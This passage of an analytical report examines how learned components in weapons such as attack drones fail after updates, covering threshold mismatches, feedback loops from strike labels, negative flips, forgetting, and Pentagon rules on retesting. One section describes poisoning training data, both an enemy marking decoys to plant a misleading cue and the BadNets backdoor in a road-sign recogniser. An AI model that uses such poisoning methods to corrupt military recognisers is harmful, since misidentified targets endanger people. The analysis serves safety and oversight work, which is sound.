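| Ranking | 73.6% |
| All three parts | 86.9% |

Correcting the activities made the captions slightly worse, by seven in 1,000. That difference could easily be chance, but individual pictures show how a correction can make a caption worse. In one, the detector wrongly listed a computer beside a teddy bear wearing glasses. When workers removed the computer from the list, the language model produced a caption about a person, because it gave a low probability to a bear in glasses.

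Such reversals hardly affected the average. The mixed difference for the two detector corrections is 68.0 − 69.1 − 57.1 + 57.8 = −0.4 points. Correcting the three parts separately gained 10.2, 1.5 and 15.8 points, or 27.5 in total, and correcting them together gained 29.1. The effects were therefore nearly additive, even though Nushi's team describes the parts as entangled. This is somewhat reassuring for a weapon's designers, but an average over 1,000 pictures can hide a few combinations that matter a great deal.

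The experiment also showed that better ranking helped more than a better detector, which the designers had expected to help most. Errors were hard to assign to one part. One caption mentioned a blender that wasn't in the image because the detector had given "blender" a middling score of 0.57, the language model had written an implausible sentence around it, and the ranking program had chosen that sentence.

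In Nushi's experiment the later parts stayed the same, so retraining them might have solved the problem. Wu, Guo and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Fixes That Fail*. They define a self-defeating improvement as a change that improves one model on its own test but makes a model further down the chain worse, even after developers retrain that model on the new outputs.

Their system looks for cars and pedestrians with two side-by-side cameras. A network estimates disparity, the sideways shift of each point between the two pictures, and written code converts it into distance:

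distance = constant / disparity

Separate networks then detect cars and pedestrians in the resulting three-dimensional scene. Wu's team compared an old version of the disparity network, trained to minimise errors in distance, with a new one trained to minimise errors in disparity. The new version did better on the chosen measure, average disparity error, at 1.21 against 1.28. The team then retrained two designs of detector on each version's outputs. The table gives average precision, a score out of 100 that rises when a detector finds more objects with fewer false alarms.

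| Objects and detector design | Old disparity network | New disparity network | True disparities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cars, Point-RCNN | 39.91 | 38.75 | 68.06 |
| Cars, Frustum PointNet | 33.64 | 32.78 | 55.46 |
| Pedestrians, Point-RCNN | 34.42 | 27.64 | 55.19 |
| Pedestrians, Frustum PointNet | 43.02 | 43.10 | 62.16 |

The formula explains the result for cars. With a constant of 400, a car 10 metres away has a disparity of 40 pixels, and an error of one pixel moves it to 400 / 39 = 10.3 metres. A car 50 metres away has a disparity of 8 pixels, and the same error moves it to 400 / 7 = 57 metres. The new network's training penalised these two errors equally. The network became more accurate within 20 metres and less accurate beyond, where most of the cars were.

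The pedestrian results need another explanation, because the test counted only pedestrians within 20 metres, where the new disparity network was better. Wu's team suspected that the detectors had learned from noisy images of distant pedestrians. When the team removed these images from the training set, the new network outscored the old one by 34.20 to 30.53 with Point-RCNN and by 46.14 to 44.10 with Frustum PointNet. However, Point-RCNN's score only returned to about its original level.

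The drops of about one point for cars could partly reflect chance variation between training runs, since Wu and colleagues give a single figure for each combination. The drop of almost seven points for pedestrians is harder to explain that way. But every detector improved greatly when given true disparities, so better inputs can help, and these failures came from a mismatch between what the first model was scored on and what the later models depended on.

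Other results are mixed. In *UBD-Bench* (2026), developers improved the camera branch of a driving model that combines several sensors, and every reported measure of the whole model improved, one of them by 4 percentage points. In *AI Agents for Photonic Integrated Circuit Design Automation* (2025), researchers chose the best-scoring language model for each step of a design process, but the overall success rate did not rise, and one step did worse than in any process that used a single model throughout. *MedForge-RSI* (2026) describes a system for detecting faked medical images that accepted seven changes in one batch. Each change was safe alone, but together they shifted the system's balance of errors, so that it recognised 94 per cent of real images but only 72 per cent of fakes. Ten further rounds of changes did not undo the shift.

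None of these experiments includes a version built from written rules. Wu and colleagues contrast learned models with traditional software modules, which they say engineers can improve without harming the rest of the system. Their description fits well-designed modules, but the F-22s that failed at the date line show that real military software is not always well designed.

### A constructed example: the new infrared detector

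The same mechanisms can occur in a weapon, as in this example with invented numbers. A manufacturer replaces a drone's infrared detector with a newly trained one that distinguishes armoured vehicles from other warm objects more accurately but also gives every object a higher score. The tracker still starts following any object that scores above 0.5, and the drone still attacks any that scores above 0.8.

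Suppose the new network adds 1 to z, the number behind each score, for every object. A score of 0.8 corresponds to z = 1.39, so an object that the old network would have given z = 0.39, and a score of 0.60, now scores 0.8. In effect, the engagement threshold has dropped from 0.8 to 0.6 without anyone editing it, and the tracker's threshold has dropped from 0.5 to 0.27.

The manufacturer tries the detector on 200 armoured vehicles and 800 other warm objects.

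| Detector and engagement threshold | Vehicles accepted | Other objects accepted | Share of accepted objects that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old detector, 0.80 | 150 | 8 | 5% |
| New detector, 0.80 | 184 | 40 | 18% |
| New detector, 0.92 | 170 | 6 | 3% |

With a threshold of 0.92, the new detector finds more vehicles and makes fewer false identifications than the old one, but if the threshold is left at 0.80, it makes five times as many false identifications as the old one. The detector's own test might not reveal this, because average precision depends on how a detector ranks objects, and adding 1 to every z leaves the ranking unchanged. *Beyond the Survey* (2026) similarly argues that average precision means less for tracking software, because trackers often use a fixed threshold.

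The tracker may depend on the old scores in more than one place. *BASE* (2023), a tracking method, takes the training detections with similar scores and widths to a new detection, and uses the share that were real to estimate how likely the new one is to be real. If 60 per cent of detections scoring 0.7 were vehicles before the update, the tracker still uses that figure afterwards, although the true share may now be 35 per cent. It would then keep following tractors that it should have dropped.

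Published measurements support parts of this example. *Beyond the Survey* tested five trackers with one detector and found that the threshold clearly affected all of them non-linearly. Two measures of tracking quality generally rose until the threshold reached about 0.5 to 0.7, then levelled off or fell. A third peaked at a lower threshold because higher thresholds caused more missed objects. *Adaptive Confidence Threshold for ByteTrack in Multi-Object Tracking* (2023) identifies the fixed, hand-tuned threshold as a limitation of a widely used tracker and proposes one that adapts.

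Commercial recognition services also change their scores for the same input over time. *Beware the evolving 'intelligent' web service!* (2020) reports that a computer vision service repeatedly given the same 6,680 images changed its labels or confidence scores for 331 of them, about 5 per cent, between the first and last responses. *HAPI* (2022) found that Microsoft's speech recognition became more confident on three of four data sets between 2020 and 2022, while services that read facial emotions barely changed. Customers can't easily inspect such updates, but a military buyer can insist on testing each one.

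The written version of the drone has a similar weakness. If a more sensitive camera reads vehicles two degrees warmer but leaves the ground unchanged, the 4-degree heat test becomes a 2-degree test and accepts more tractors. But engineers can check the camera's readings against an object of known temperature, while they can check a score of 0.8 only against labelled images, and the result depends on which images they choose.

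Recalibrating the detector's scores or raising both thresholds would fix this example. Sculley's team recommends learning thresholds from held-out data instead of setting them by hand. All these remedies work only if somebody knows that the tracker and the attack decision both use the score. *Software Dependencies 2.0* (2025), a study of open-source projects that reuse trained models, warns that small changes in one model's output can silently break the components that use it.

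### A constructed example: strikes that become training labels

If the manufacturer fields the new detector with the old threshold, drones in the situations shown in the table attack 184 armoured vehicles and 40 other objects. To confirm each strike, the detector rescores the last picture before impact. It gives the 40 wrong targets high scores again, so the record lists all 224 targets as confirmed vehicles and the apparent accuracy is 100 per cent instead of the true 82 per cent.

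The manufacturer adds these pictures to the training set for the next version, labelled "vehicle". Training on the 40 wrong labels makes the network score similar objects higher, so it attacks more of them, confirms those attacks too, and produces more wrong labels. The 16 vehicles that the drones missed are never recorded. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) describes the same gap in lending, where a bank that follows a model's recommendations gets repayment data only for the loans it approved.

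This is a direct loop in Sculley's terms, although many later writers, including Tukur and colleagues, would call it hidden if nobody had recorded where the labels came from. A loop can also form between two systems. A planning program might send more drones to areas with many past detections. Those drones would produce more detections there, including false ones, and the program would send still more drones. *A Mathematical Model of the Hidden Feedback Loop Effect in Machine Learning* (2024) cites a similar finding by Ensign and colleagues that a predictive policing system's predictions altered the crime records it learned from.

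The error from a feedback loop can level off instead of growing without limit. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) simulated a model whose decisions changed the outcomes it later learned from, raising or lowering their probability by 20 per cent. The model started out unbiased, but its average error grew and then settled after roughly 10,000 steps at about 0.2, in opposite directions for two groups. In the drone example, 40 wrong labels would hardly matter among 100,000 good ones, but could matter a lot if the manufacturer had only a few hundred pictures of a new enemy vehicle.

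According to *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (2023), retraining creates no loop of this kind if new examples enter the training set regardless of the model's decisions. The manufacturer could therefore break the loop by having a person label a random sample of everything the drones saw, including objects they ignored. Confirmation by a second sensor would help less, because it would still leave out the missed vehicles. Engineers working on the written version would make the same mistake if they loosened its heat test after reading the same false record.

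None of the studies discussed here documents a military case of either example. This is only weak evidence that no such case exists, because almost all the studies examined civilian systems and armed forces have good reasons not to publish such failures.

### Interdependence analysis for naval weapons

Nagy and Miller (2021), in *Interdependence Analysis for Artificial Intelligence System Safety*, describe a difficulty in certifying US Navy weapons that contain learned components. The Naval Ordnance Safety and Security Activity, which certifies the Navy's weapons as safe, requires close inspection of the code behind any safety-critical function. Nagy and Miller consider this impractical for a trained model, so they look for ways to make the function less critical by involving a person.

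In their method, an analyst builds a table that breaks a mission into tasks, lists the abilities each task needs, and notes which component supplies each ability and which person could support it. For every pair, the analyst asks whether the person can observe what the component is doing, predict what it will do next, and direct it to do something else. Colours show how well the component and the person could each do the job. The analyst can then see which tasks can be completed in several ways and which depend on one component.

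Nagy and Miller apply this method to robots that deliver packages. One row covers a vision program that identifies the customer. A person watching the robot's camera can check the identification, so the program no longer acts alone. They add that such a check may not be feasible in other systems, and that the Navy might then have to accept the risk. This makes the method less useful for a drone that must attack within seconds or without a radio link. They also acknowledge that a person who can alter the robot's data can introduce errors, and they propose training as the remedy.

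The analysis covers links between people and components and doesn't directly address links among the components. Nagy and Miller multiply 31 possible causes of failure by at least 15 weapon functions and get 465 combinations to assess. Each combination is a single cause affecting a single function. Perrow's accidents require at least two failures, and the table has no column for the 465 × 464 / 2 = 107,880 possible pairs.

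Nagy and Miller come closest to describing a system accident in a hypothetical story elsewhere in the paper. A ship's crew downloads new training data for a weapon over a poor connection. The download breaks off several times, but the crew thinks it is complete because of an error in the checksums, which should reveal a damaged file. The weapon may now malfunction in ways that nobody can predict or check. A damaged file of hand-written code could do the same, but engineers could at least compare the code's behaviour with a specification. Nagy and Miller advise against updating training data on deployed platforms until the Navy understands the process better. They conclude that their method does not completely solve the certification problem.

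### How well the mechanisms fit Perrow's marks of complexity

The Google mechanisms correspond to several of the eight marks in Perrow's encyclopedia entry, though none of them fits exactly.

| Mechanism | Closest marks | Where the match fails |
|---|---|---|
| Entanglement | Interconnected subsystems, limited understanding | Some of it is inside a single model, and much of it appears only on retraining |
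| Correction cascade | Limited substitutions | Engineers build the chain deliberately and can replace it with one model, at a cost |
| Undeclared consumer | Interconnected subsystems | Ordinary software has it too, and access controls can prevent it |
| Unstable data dependency | Indirect information | The change happens at an update, when testers have time to look for its effects |
| Fixed threshold after an update | Common-mode connections, multiple and interacting controls | The threshold is written code, and one end-to-end test could expose the problem |
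| Hidden feedback loop | Feedback loops | The loop takes weeks or months and stops if developers stop retraining |

These mechanisms involve data connections, which can link components at opposite ends of a weapon or in different countries, so none of them corresponds to proximity, the mark of interactive complexity illustrated by the leaking tanker.

Timing is the largest difference. At Three Mile Island the failures combined within seconds, while the operators were trying to understand them. Most of the interactions that Sculley's team describes begin when somebody changes a component, and developers may then have weeks to find the effect. This slack makes the system loosely coupled, and Google could usually afford a week of lower advertising revenue. A weapon's developers have the same slack before release, but they lose it once the weapon is in use. Like the valves that workers at Three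 Mile Island left closed after a test, the mismatch between detector and threshold would have no effect at first. When a tractor appeared, the drone would attack it within seconds.

The mechanisms also differ in how much they depend on training. Undeclared consumers and stale thresholds occur wherever programs share data. Entanglement and the self-defeating improvements that Wu's team measured depend more on training, because a training program adapts each model to the errors of the models before it, and no engineer has to choose or record that adaptation. This is the clearest way learned components could add unplanned interactions. The measured effects range from almost nothing to about seven points of average precision. They were measured in civilian systems where the researchers could find the cause afterwards.

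## Weapons whose models are retrained or adapt after fielding

A mismatch between a detector and its threshold starts with an update, so the risk depends on how a weapon's network can change after delivery. The manufacturer can freeze the weights permanently, replace the whole weights file from time to time, or let the network adjust its own weights during a mission.

The US Department of Defense treats replacing a weapon's model as normal. Its Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires testers to confirm that the algorithms in a weapon containing AI can be rapidly reprogrammed on new input data. Before fielding, senior officials must also verify that developers can correct unintended behaviour quickly. The directive does not show how often recognisers in fielded weapons have been retrained.

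Adaptation during use has a longer history in steering than in target recognition. Sharma, Lavretsky and Wise (2006) described flight tests of precision-guided munitions with an adaptive autopilot, which adjusts its own coefficients in flight. Such an autopilot gets constant feedback, because it can compare the turn it commanded with the turn that followed. A target recogniser gets no such feedback, because nobody tells it during the mission whether it identified an object correctly. Training on its own labels would reinforce its mistakes. A target recogniser that retrains itself in flight therefore still seems to be only a proposal.

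Some video trackers adapt during flight without any change to their weights. They keep a picture of the target and update it every few frames so that they can follow a vehicle as it turns. If a tree partly hides the vehicle, the tracker may copy some of the tree into its picture and end up following the tree. Its behaviour therefore depends on the images it processed earlier in the flight.

Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* describes the V2U, a Russian attack drone that can reportedly find, select and attack targets without an operator. A drone could do all of that with fixed weights, so a weapon can be autonomous without adapting after fielding.

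### Why a more accurate model can surprise its users

Suppose a manufacturer tests two versions of a recogniser on the same 100 pictures. The old version gets 90 right and the new one gets 92.

| | New version right | New version wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 86 | 4 |
| Old version wrong | 6 | 4 |

The update fixes 6 errors and introduces 4, reducing the total from 10 to 8. The new errors are negative flips, cases that the old version got right and the new one gets wrong. The number of negative flips can't be worked out from the two versions' accuracy alone, because a drop from 10 errors to 8 could involve anywhere from 0 to 8 of them. Here, a crew used to the old version would not expect 4 of the new version's 8 errors.

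A test this small doesn't even establish that the new version is better. If fixes and negative flips were equally likely, six or more of the ten changes would still be fixes about 38 per cent of the time.

Negative flips can appear even when developers change nothing on purpose. Replacing one of D'Amour's networks with another that differed only in its random seed could cause negative flips in up to about 8 per cent of cases, without improving average accuracy.

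Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2021), in *Positive-Congruent Training*, tried to reduce such flips in image classifiers. They trained the new network to give outputs close to the old network's, with extra weight on images the old network had classified correctly, because copying it everywhere would also have preserved its errors. They found that combining several networks into one reference model reduced negative flips further. This makes sense if many flips come from the quirks of a single training run, because averaging cancels some of the quirks. But a small drone may not have the computing power to run several networks at once.

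The effect of a negative flip depends on the people using the model. Suppose a drone's operator has learned the ten kinds of scene in which the old version fails, checks those scenes personally and always gets them right, so that the operator and the old version together make no mistakes in the 100 cases. After the update, the operator keeps checking the same ten scenes. Six of the checks are now unnecessary, and the four new errors pass unchecked. The recogniser alone now gets 92 cases right instead of 90, but it and the operator together get 96 right instead of 100.

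In *Updates in Human-AI Teams* (2019), Bansal, Nushi and colleagues had online workers inspect products on a simulated assembly line and decide when to trust an AI's recommendation. The workers saw the result of each decision, so they could learn where the AI went wrong. The researchers then replaced the AI with a more accurate version. When the new version made errors where the workers had not learned to expect them, the team could perform worse than before the update.

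Bansal's team measures an update's compatibility as the share of the old version's correct answers that the new version also gets right. In the example, this is 86 / 90, or about 96 per cent. Ordinary retraining did not produce compatible updates on the team's three sets of real data, which concerned reoffending, deaths in hospital and credit risk. The proposed remedy changes what the training program minimises:

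ordinary loss + λ × loss on the cases the old version got right

Suppose the new version gives a vehicle a score of 0.3. The ordinary loss is −ln(0.3) = 1.20. With λ = 1, the loss rises to 2.41 if the old version recognised that vehicle. A larger λ prevents more negative flips but limits how much the network can improve elsewhere.

An AI's weaknesses were relatively easy to learn on the assembly line. A drone crew may see only a few attacks before the next update, and may never find out whether a burning object was a tank or a decoy. Crews who never learned the old version's errors lose less when it is updated, but they are also worse at catching the errors of either version.

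Hand-written software has the same problem, since a programmer who fixes one fault can create another. But if an engineer raises the drone's heat test from 4 degrees to 6, anyone reading the code can work out that cooler vehicles will now fail it. Retraining can change every weight in a network, and comparing the old and new weights gives little idea of which pictures the network will classify differently. Developers have to run both versions to find out.

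That comparison needs fewer labels than a full test. If the only possible answers are "vehicle" and "not vehicle", a flip can occur only where the two versions disagree. In the example they disagree on 10 pictures, so a person could find all 4 negative flips by labelling those 10 instead of all 100. Finding rare flips still requires a lot of footage. If one picture in 1,000 flips, a sample of 1,000 has a 63 per cent chance of including at least one, and a sample of about 3,000 has a 95 per cent chance.

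### Forgetting

Retraining can also destroy an earlier skill. A network that learned to recognise vehicles in snow and is then retrained only on summer pictures may get worse in snow, because nothing in the new training preserves the weights that mattered only there. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting.

An invented network with a single weight, w, shows why retraining on new data can worsen performance on old data. Its loss is (w − 2)² on snow pictures and (w − 5)² on summer pictures. Training on snow pictures sets w to 2. Retraining on summer pictures alone then moves w to 5, which raises the loss on snow pictures from 0 to 9. Training on both sets together sets w to 3.5, where each loss is 2.25. A real network has so many weights that some combination may suit both seasons, but training on summer pictures alone doesn't favor that combination over one that suits only summer.

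Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2017), in *Overcoming Catastrophic Forgetting in Neural Networks*, estimated how important each weight was to the old task and added a penalty for changing the important ones. In the one-weight example, the program might minimise

(w − 5)² + 2 × (w − 2)²

which gives w = 3, a loss of 1 on snow and a loss of 4 on summer. The method helped networks learn a series of digit-recognition tasks and Atari games. It needs an estimate of which weights matter, and it makes the new task harder to learn when the two tasks really conflict.

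In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared two ways of retraining large models, mainly language models. Reinforcement learning caused less forgetting than training on worked examples, even when both did equally well on the new task. The amount of forgetting depended on how far retraining shifted the model's outputs on the new task. Developers might therefore get some warning of forgetting by measuring this shift, without the old test data, although results from language models are a poor guide to exactly how much an infrared recogniser would forget.

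The simplest way to protect a network's existing skills during retraining is to keep old pictures in the training set and old conditions in the test set. The network may still lose a skill, because new pictures of some vehicle types can make it worse at recognising others, as they did in Shaya's radar experiments.

Forgetting is especially a problem for an army because the damage may not appear for months. Suppose developers retrain a drone's model every month on the latest three months of footage. By September, the training set contains no snow. If their tests use the same recent footage, each update passes. The damage then appears at the first snowfall, in every drone with the new weights.

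### Ukraine's battlefield data

The war in Ukraine gives both sides a strong reason to retrain their models, because vehicles, camouflage and jamming keep changing. The war also produces an enormous amount of drone video.

*Ukraine collects vast war data trove to train AI models* (2024), by the news agency Reuters, is some of the best independent reporting on how this video is collected. It describes OCHI, a non-profit Ukrainian system that gathers video from thousands of drone crews. OCHI began as a way for commanders to see footage from several crews on one screen, and its operators later realised that the recordings could train AI. The defence ministry's separate system, Avengers, collects video from drones and fixed cameras and uses AI to find Russian equipment. Reuters got its figures for the equipment Avengers finds from the ministry, and its figures for the video OCHI holds from OCHI's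 founder. It did not test any models trained on the video.

In a study of Ukrainian military AI for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, Kateryna Bondar (2025) describes a preference for small models trained on small, specific data sets. These models fit on cheap onboard chips, and developers can retrain them quickly. But their small size and small data sets also make them more sensitive to each new batch of pictures, including bad ones.

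Ukraine also has a defence AI centre called A1. Such a centre can bring data and developers together, but its existence is not evidence that drones receive better models or receive them sooner.

Footage has to go through several steps before it changes what a drone does. Crews record and upload the video. People label the vehicles in it, perhaps by correcting labels that software has suggested. Developers retrain the network and test it, and someone loads the new file onto drones. In a hypothetical case, collecting the video might take 2 days, labelling 5, training 1 and testing 3. If units load new software only onto newly delivered drones, and those drones wait 30 days in storage, the whole cycle takes up to 41 days, even if the model can be retrained overnight.

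Cheap attack drones also shorten the cycle because each one flies a single attack. New deliveries soon replace the drones carrying the old model, so nobody has to recall them for an update. A reusable aircraft might carry its old model for years unless someone updates it.

Ukrainian drones also don't all use AI for the same task. Just Security describes Operation Spiderweb, the June 2025 attack on Russian airfields, as a mixed case. Operators selected the final target groups on their screens, and the drones could use onboard vision to continue after losing the radio link. An update that made the model worse would matter most after the drone lost the link, when the operator could no longer correct it. Hit rates are better evidence of whether Ukraine's models work, but they alone don't show whether the latest update helped.

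### Mislabelled and corrupted data

The enemy has some control over what cameras record on a battlefield, so it may be able to corrupt a training set made from that footage without gaining access to a computer.

Suppose an enemy paints a white stripe on every decoy tank. Drones attack the decoys, and reviewers study the wreckage and label the pictures "not vehicle". The stripe now appears in the training set only on decoys, so the next version of the network may learn to treat it as a sign of a decoy. The enemy then paints the stripe on real tanks. None of the labels was wrong, and a test on last month's footage would show nothing unusual, because that footage contains no real tank with a stripe.

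An enemy with access to the training data could plant a hidden weakness. In *BadNets* (2017), Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg added altered pictures to the training set of a road-sign recogniser. The network still read ordinary signs well, but it misread stop signs carrying a small sticker as speed-limit signs. Some of the effect survived when the researchers retrained the network on another country's road signs. Retraining a contaminated public model on clean combat footage may therefore fail to remove the weakness.

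Honest errors are probably more common. A reviewer may have to decide from half a second of shaky infrared video whether a vehicle is Russian or Ukrainian, or whether it is a tank or a lorry. Adding reviewers won't help if they all follow the same bad instruction.

Developers could limit the damage by recording where each picture came from, having people who did not see the drone's score label a sample, and keeping a test set that did not come from the same units. They could also add stripes to pictures of their own vehicles, so that the network can't rely on the marking. All of this takes time, which an army may not think it has when its drones are missing targets every day. Written rules are harder to corrupt in this way, because a heat test changes only when an engineer edits it. But an enemy who knows that the limit is 4 degrees can try to cool a vehicle below it.

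### What rules require after a model changes

Directive 3000.09 has the most detailed published rules on the subject. In June 2026, Donald Trump ordered an update to the January 2023 version, and Just Security reports that his memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days. IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* reports that the Pentagon had not released the new version by late September, so the 2023 text was still in force.

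It sets two levels of scrutiny for a changed model, the first of which is testing. After a weapon's initial operational tests, developers must check, under the direction of the Pentagon's chief operational tester, that any further change has not degraded critical safety features. They must use automated tools, such as simulation, whenever feasible. The military service that owns the weapon must also watch for changes in its design or surroundings that call for more tests.

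The second level is a new review by three senior officials, once before formal development and again before fielding. It applies to an approved autonomous weapon if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures "substantially differ" from those the officials approved, so that it falls outside the approval. The directive sets no numerical threshold for "substantially", so a retrained recogniser that behaves differently in 10 cases out of 100 might or might not need a new review.

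Many weapons don't need the senior review. The directive exempts semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only the individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. If an operator picks a tank and the drone's network only tracks it during the dive, the manufacturer can retrain that network repeatedly without a senior review, although the testing rules still apply. The exemption also covers some supervised defensive weapons. The deputy secretary of defence can waive the review for other weapons in cases of urgent military need.

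Just Security adds that some weapons can already operate autonomously and count as semi-autonomous only because of how the military chooses to use them. If an update makes the recogniser more accurate, commanders may be tempted to stop asking an operator to approve each target. That change in procedure would be bigger than the change to the weights, and under the directive it would require a senior review unless another exemption applied.

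Some of the retesting rules seem better suited to written software than to trained networks. Testers must look for new "operating states", and they may have to retest the whole weapon if its state transition matrix changes. The directive defines this matrix as a table of the system's ability to move from one state to another. Suppose the drone's states are searching, tracking, attacking and returning. After retraining, it has the same states and the same possible moves between them, but different objects send it from tracking to attacking. A tester who lists only the four states would find nothing new. If the tester also counts the recogniser's score as part of the state, every retraining would have to be treated as a change. The directive defines a state as any variable reflecting the system's status, which is broad enough for either reading.

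The directive requires the services to review training periodically so that operators understand what the weapon can and can't do in realistic conditions. It doesn't expressly require new training after every model update, so a crew could operate a new version before the next review.

Before fielding, officials must also verify that someone is monitoring for changes in surroundings, data inputs and use that could contribute to failures. This may not always happen in practice. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes a survey by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. Three of ten officials did not know whether their AI projects would have continuous monitoring after deployment. The officials' projects came from a pool of more than 300 and included surveillance and planning tools,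 some at an early stage, so 30 per cent is not a reliable estimate for weapons. The office also found that the Pentagon division that helps teach staff the guidelines had filled only three of its ten authorised posts.

Recent US orders place more emphasis on speed. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* describes a memorandum on counter-drone weapons that Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, signed on 28 September 2026. It bars the services from repeating a safety review for the same system and use unless a material change creates new risk. This rule avoids duplicate paperwork but is hard to apply to a retrained network, because only testing can show whether retraining has created a new risk. The memorandum also directs approvers to reuse test results from other services, which is safe for a trained component only if both services have the same weights.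 Vincent's (2026) *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* reports that Hegseth issued a corrected copy of recent counter-drone guidance in November, so some details of the September text may have changed.

A separate Pentagon policy could make retesting faster. ExecutiveGov's *DOW CIO Issues Accelerated Mission Software Policy* reports that organisations must run automated systems for building and delivering software, and connect operational evaluations to them. Developers could use such a system to run the old and new recognisers on the same footage and hold back an update that causes too many negative flips. The policy also requires a list of the components in each custom program. These lists can help show which version a drone carries, but not which pictures that version gets wrong.

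Article 36 of the 1977 additional protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires its parties to check whether a new weapon would be lawful, but it doesn't define how much retraining makes a weapon new. The US directive is clearer because it requires legal reviews of modifications as well as purchases.

A proposed United Nations framework on autonomous weapons included language requiring them to operate in a "predictable" and "reliable" manner, but IANS, citing the Washington Post, reports that US and Russian diplomats removed it. The final text also no longer refers to design and development, explainability or traceability. The framework's recommendations would not have been binding in any case, but a predictability requirement would have given governments a reason to ask how a weapon's behaviour changes after an update.

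### Updating or leaving the model alone

Refusing an update keeps the crew's experience relevant only if the battlefield stays much the same. Suppose the enemy begins to cover half its vehicles with netting. The old recogniser still gets 90 in 100 right on uncovered vehicles but only 70 on covered ones, an average of 80. A version retrained on recent footage gets 92 and 88, an average of 90. Even with 4 negative flips per 100 uncovered vehicles, it makes half as many mistakes as the old version. The crew's knowledge of the old version is also less useful, because netting makes that version fail in new ways.

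The case for waiting is stronger when the gain is small. An improvement from 90 to 92 percent on the same kind of picture may not justify making every crew relearn the recogniser's weaknesses, especially if the test is too small to show that the improvement is real. Frequent small updates are the worst for familiarity, because a crew that needs 50 attacks to learn how a version behaves, but gets a new version every 30, never finishes learning any of them.

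Updates also spread unevenly. If a unit's drones carry any of three recognisers, two trackers and two sets of thresholds, the unit may have 12 combinations, of which the developers may have tested only three or four. This adds interactions between components, because a threshold that suits one recogniser may be wrong for another. Two drones could respond differently to the same tractor, and the operator might be unable to tell why.

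Mixed versions make it less likely that the whole fleet fails together, but probably not by much, because networks trained on nearly the same pictures share many errors. An army that wants diversity would do better to plan for it than to rely on a slow rollout.

Developers can manage much of this by releasing the recogniser, tracker and thresholds as one tested set, giving each unit a single version at a time, logging the version with every attack and keeping the old set in case the new one performs worse. They can also show crews pictures of the negative flips before the update arrives. But developers of a retrained network can usually offer only examples, so the crew has to guess what the examples have in common, whereas an engineer who has changed a written heat test can tell the crew in one sentence which vehicles will now fail it.

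## Can monitors or operators detect a failing network in time?

A crew that cannot predict which pictures a retrained network will get wrong could still prevent harm by catching each error as it happens. Complexity in Perrow's sense depends on what operators can see and understand, so a reliable warning of failure would make a weapon less complex even if nobody could explain the network's weights.

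Scharre writes that control over an autonomous system consists of predicting what the system will do and correcting it when it does something else. The damage from a failure depends partly on how long a person or device takes to notice that something is wrong, perhaps find the cause, and act. The operators at Three Mile Island knew almost at once that something was wrong, but took far longer to find the causes.

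### Eight seconds or five minutes

Suppose a drone starts its final dive 300 metres from the target at 30 metres a second, so it will hit in 10 seconds. Swerving enough to miss by 10 metres takes one second at a sideways acceleration of 20 metres per second squared (½ × 20 × 1² = 10), and delays in the video and radio links might take up another second. That leaves the operator about 8 seconds to notice a failure and call off the attack. In a slower, supervised engagement, the drone might circle for five minutes while the operator compares its pictures with a map and data from other sensors.

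| Task | Final dive, about 8 seconds | Supervised engagement, about 5 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing that something is wrong | Feasible for an automatic monitor; a person has one or two good looks | Feasible for both |
| Finding the cause | Hardly possible | Sometimes possible, if the display shows more than a score |
| Acting before harm | Only by breaking off, and only if the radio link works or the drone can do it alone | The operator withholds approval |

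An operator doesn't need to find the cause of a failure if one response is safe whatever the cause. A drone, for example, can often break off its mission and land in an empty field. The reactor operators had no such option, because the core kept producing heat after the shutdown and the right response depended on which valve was at fault. A weapon that defends a ship against missiles is more like the reactor, because holding fire can be as deadly as shooting at the wrong object.

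### Confidence scores and calibration

The simplest warning signal is the confidence score that the network already produces. If the score falls whenever the network is likely to be wrong, a written rule can require the attack to stop when the score is below a set limit. This works only if the score stays calibrated in the conditions where the network fails.

Researchers usually measure calibration with the expected calibration error. They sort the network's answers into groups with similar scores, and in each group compare the average score with the share of answers that were right. The error is the average of these gaps, weighted by the size of each group:

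expected calibration error = sum over groups of (share of answers in the group) × |accuracy − average score|

The table below uses invented data for 100 objects that a network labelled "vehicle" in summer and another 100 in snow. The scores are the same in both seasons.

| Average score | Objects | Really vehicles, summer | Gap | Really vehicles, snow | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 20 | 13 (65%) | 0.05 | 8 (40%) | 0.20 |
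| 0.80 | 30 | 24 (80%) | 0.00 | 15 (50%) | 0.30 |
| 0.95 | 50 | 46 (92%) | 0.03 | 35 (70%) | 0.25 |

In summer the error is 0.2 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0 + 0.5 × 0.03 = 0.025. In snow it is 0.2 × 0.20 + 0.3 × 0.30 + 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.255. Among the objects scoring about 0.95, the number of mistakes rises from 4 to 15, but the operator's screen looks the same as it did in summer.

A low calibration error doesn't make a score useful as a warning. If 40 per cent of all objects are vehicles, a network that scores every object 0.4 has a calibration error of zero, but the operator can't use its scores to tell which objects are vehicles. The measured error also depends on how the researchers group the scores, especially when the test set is small.

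*Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019) was an early large comparison of calibration under distribution shift. The researchers damaged ImageNet photographs in 16 ways, such as blurring, at five levels of severity. One remedy they tested was temperature scaling, in which developers divide the number z behind each score by a constant T, chosen on held-out images. With T = 2, the tractor's score of 0.93 (z = 2.59) becomes 0.78. The ranking of objects stays the same, but the scores become less extreme. Another remedy was an ensemble, which averages the outputs of several networks (ten in this study) trained from different random starting weights.

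| Method | Median calibration error on damaged photographs | Error exceeded in the worst quarter of cases |
|---|---|---|
| One network, unadjusted | 0.102 | 0.164 |
| One network with temperature scaling | 0.072 | 0.129 |
| Ensemble of ten networks | 0.032 | 0.053 |

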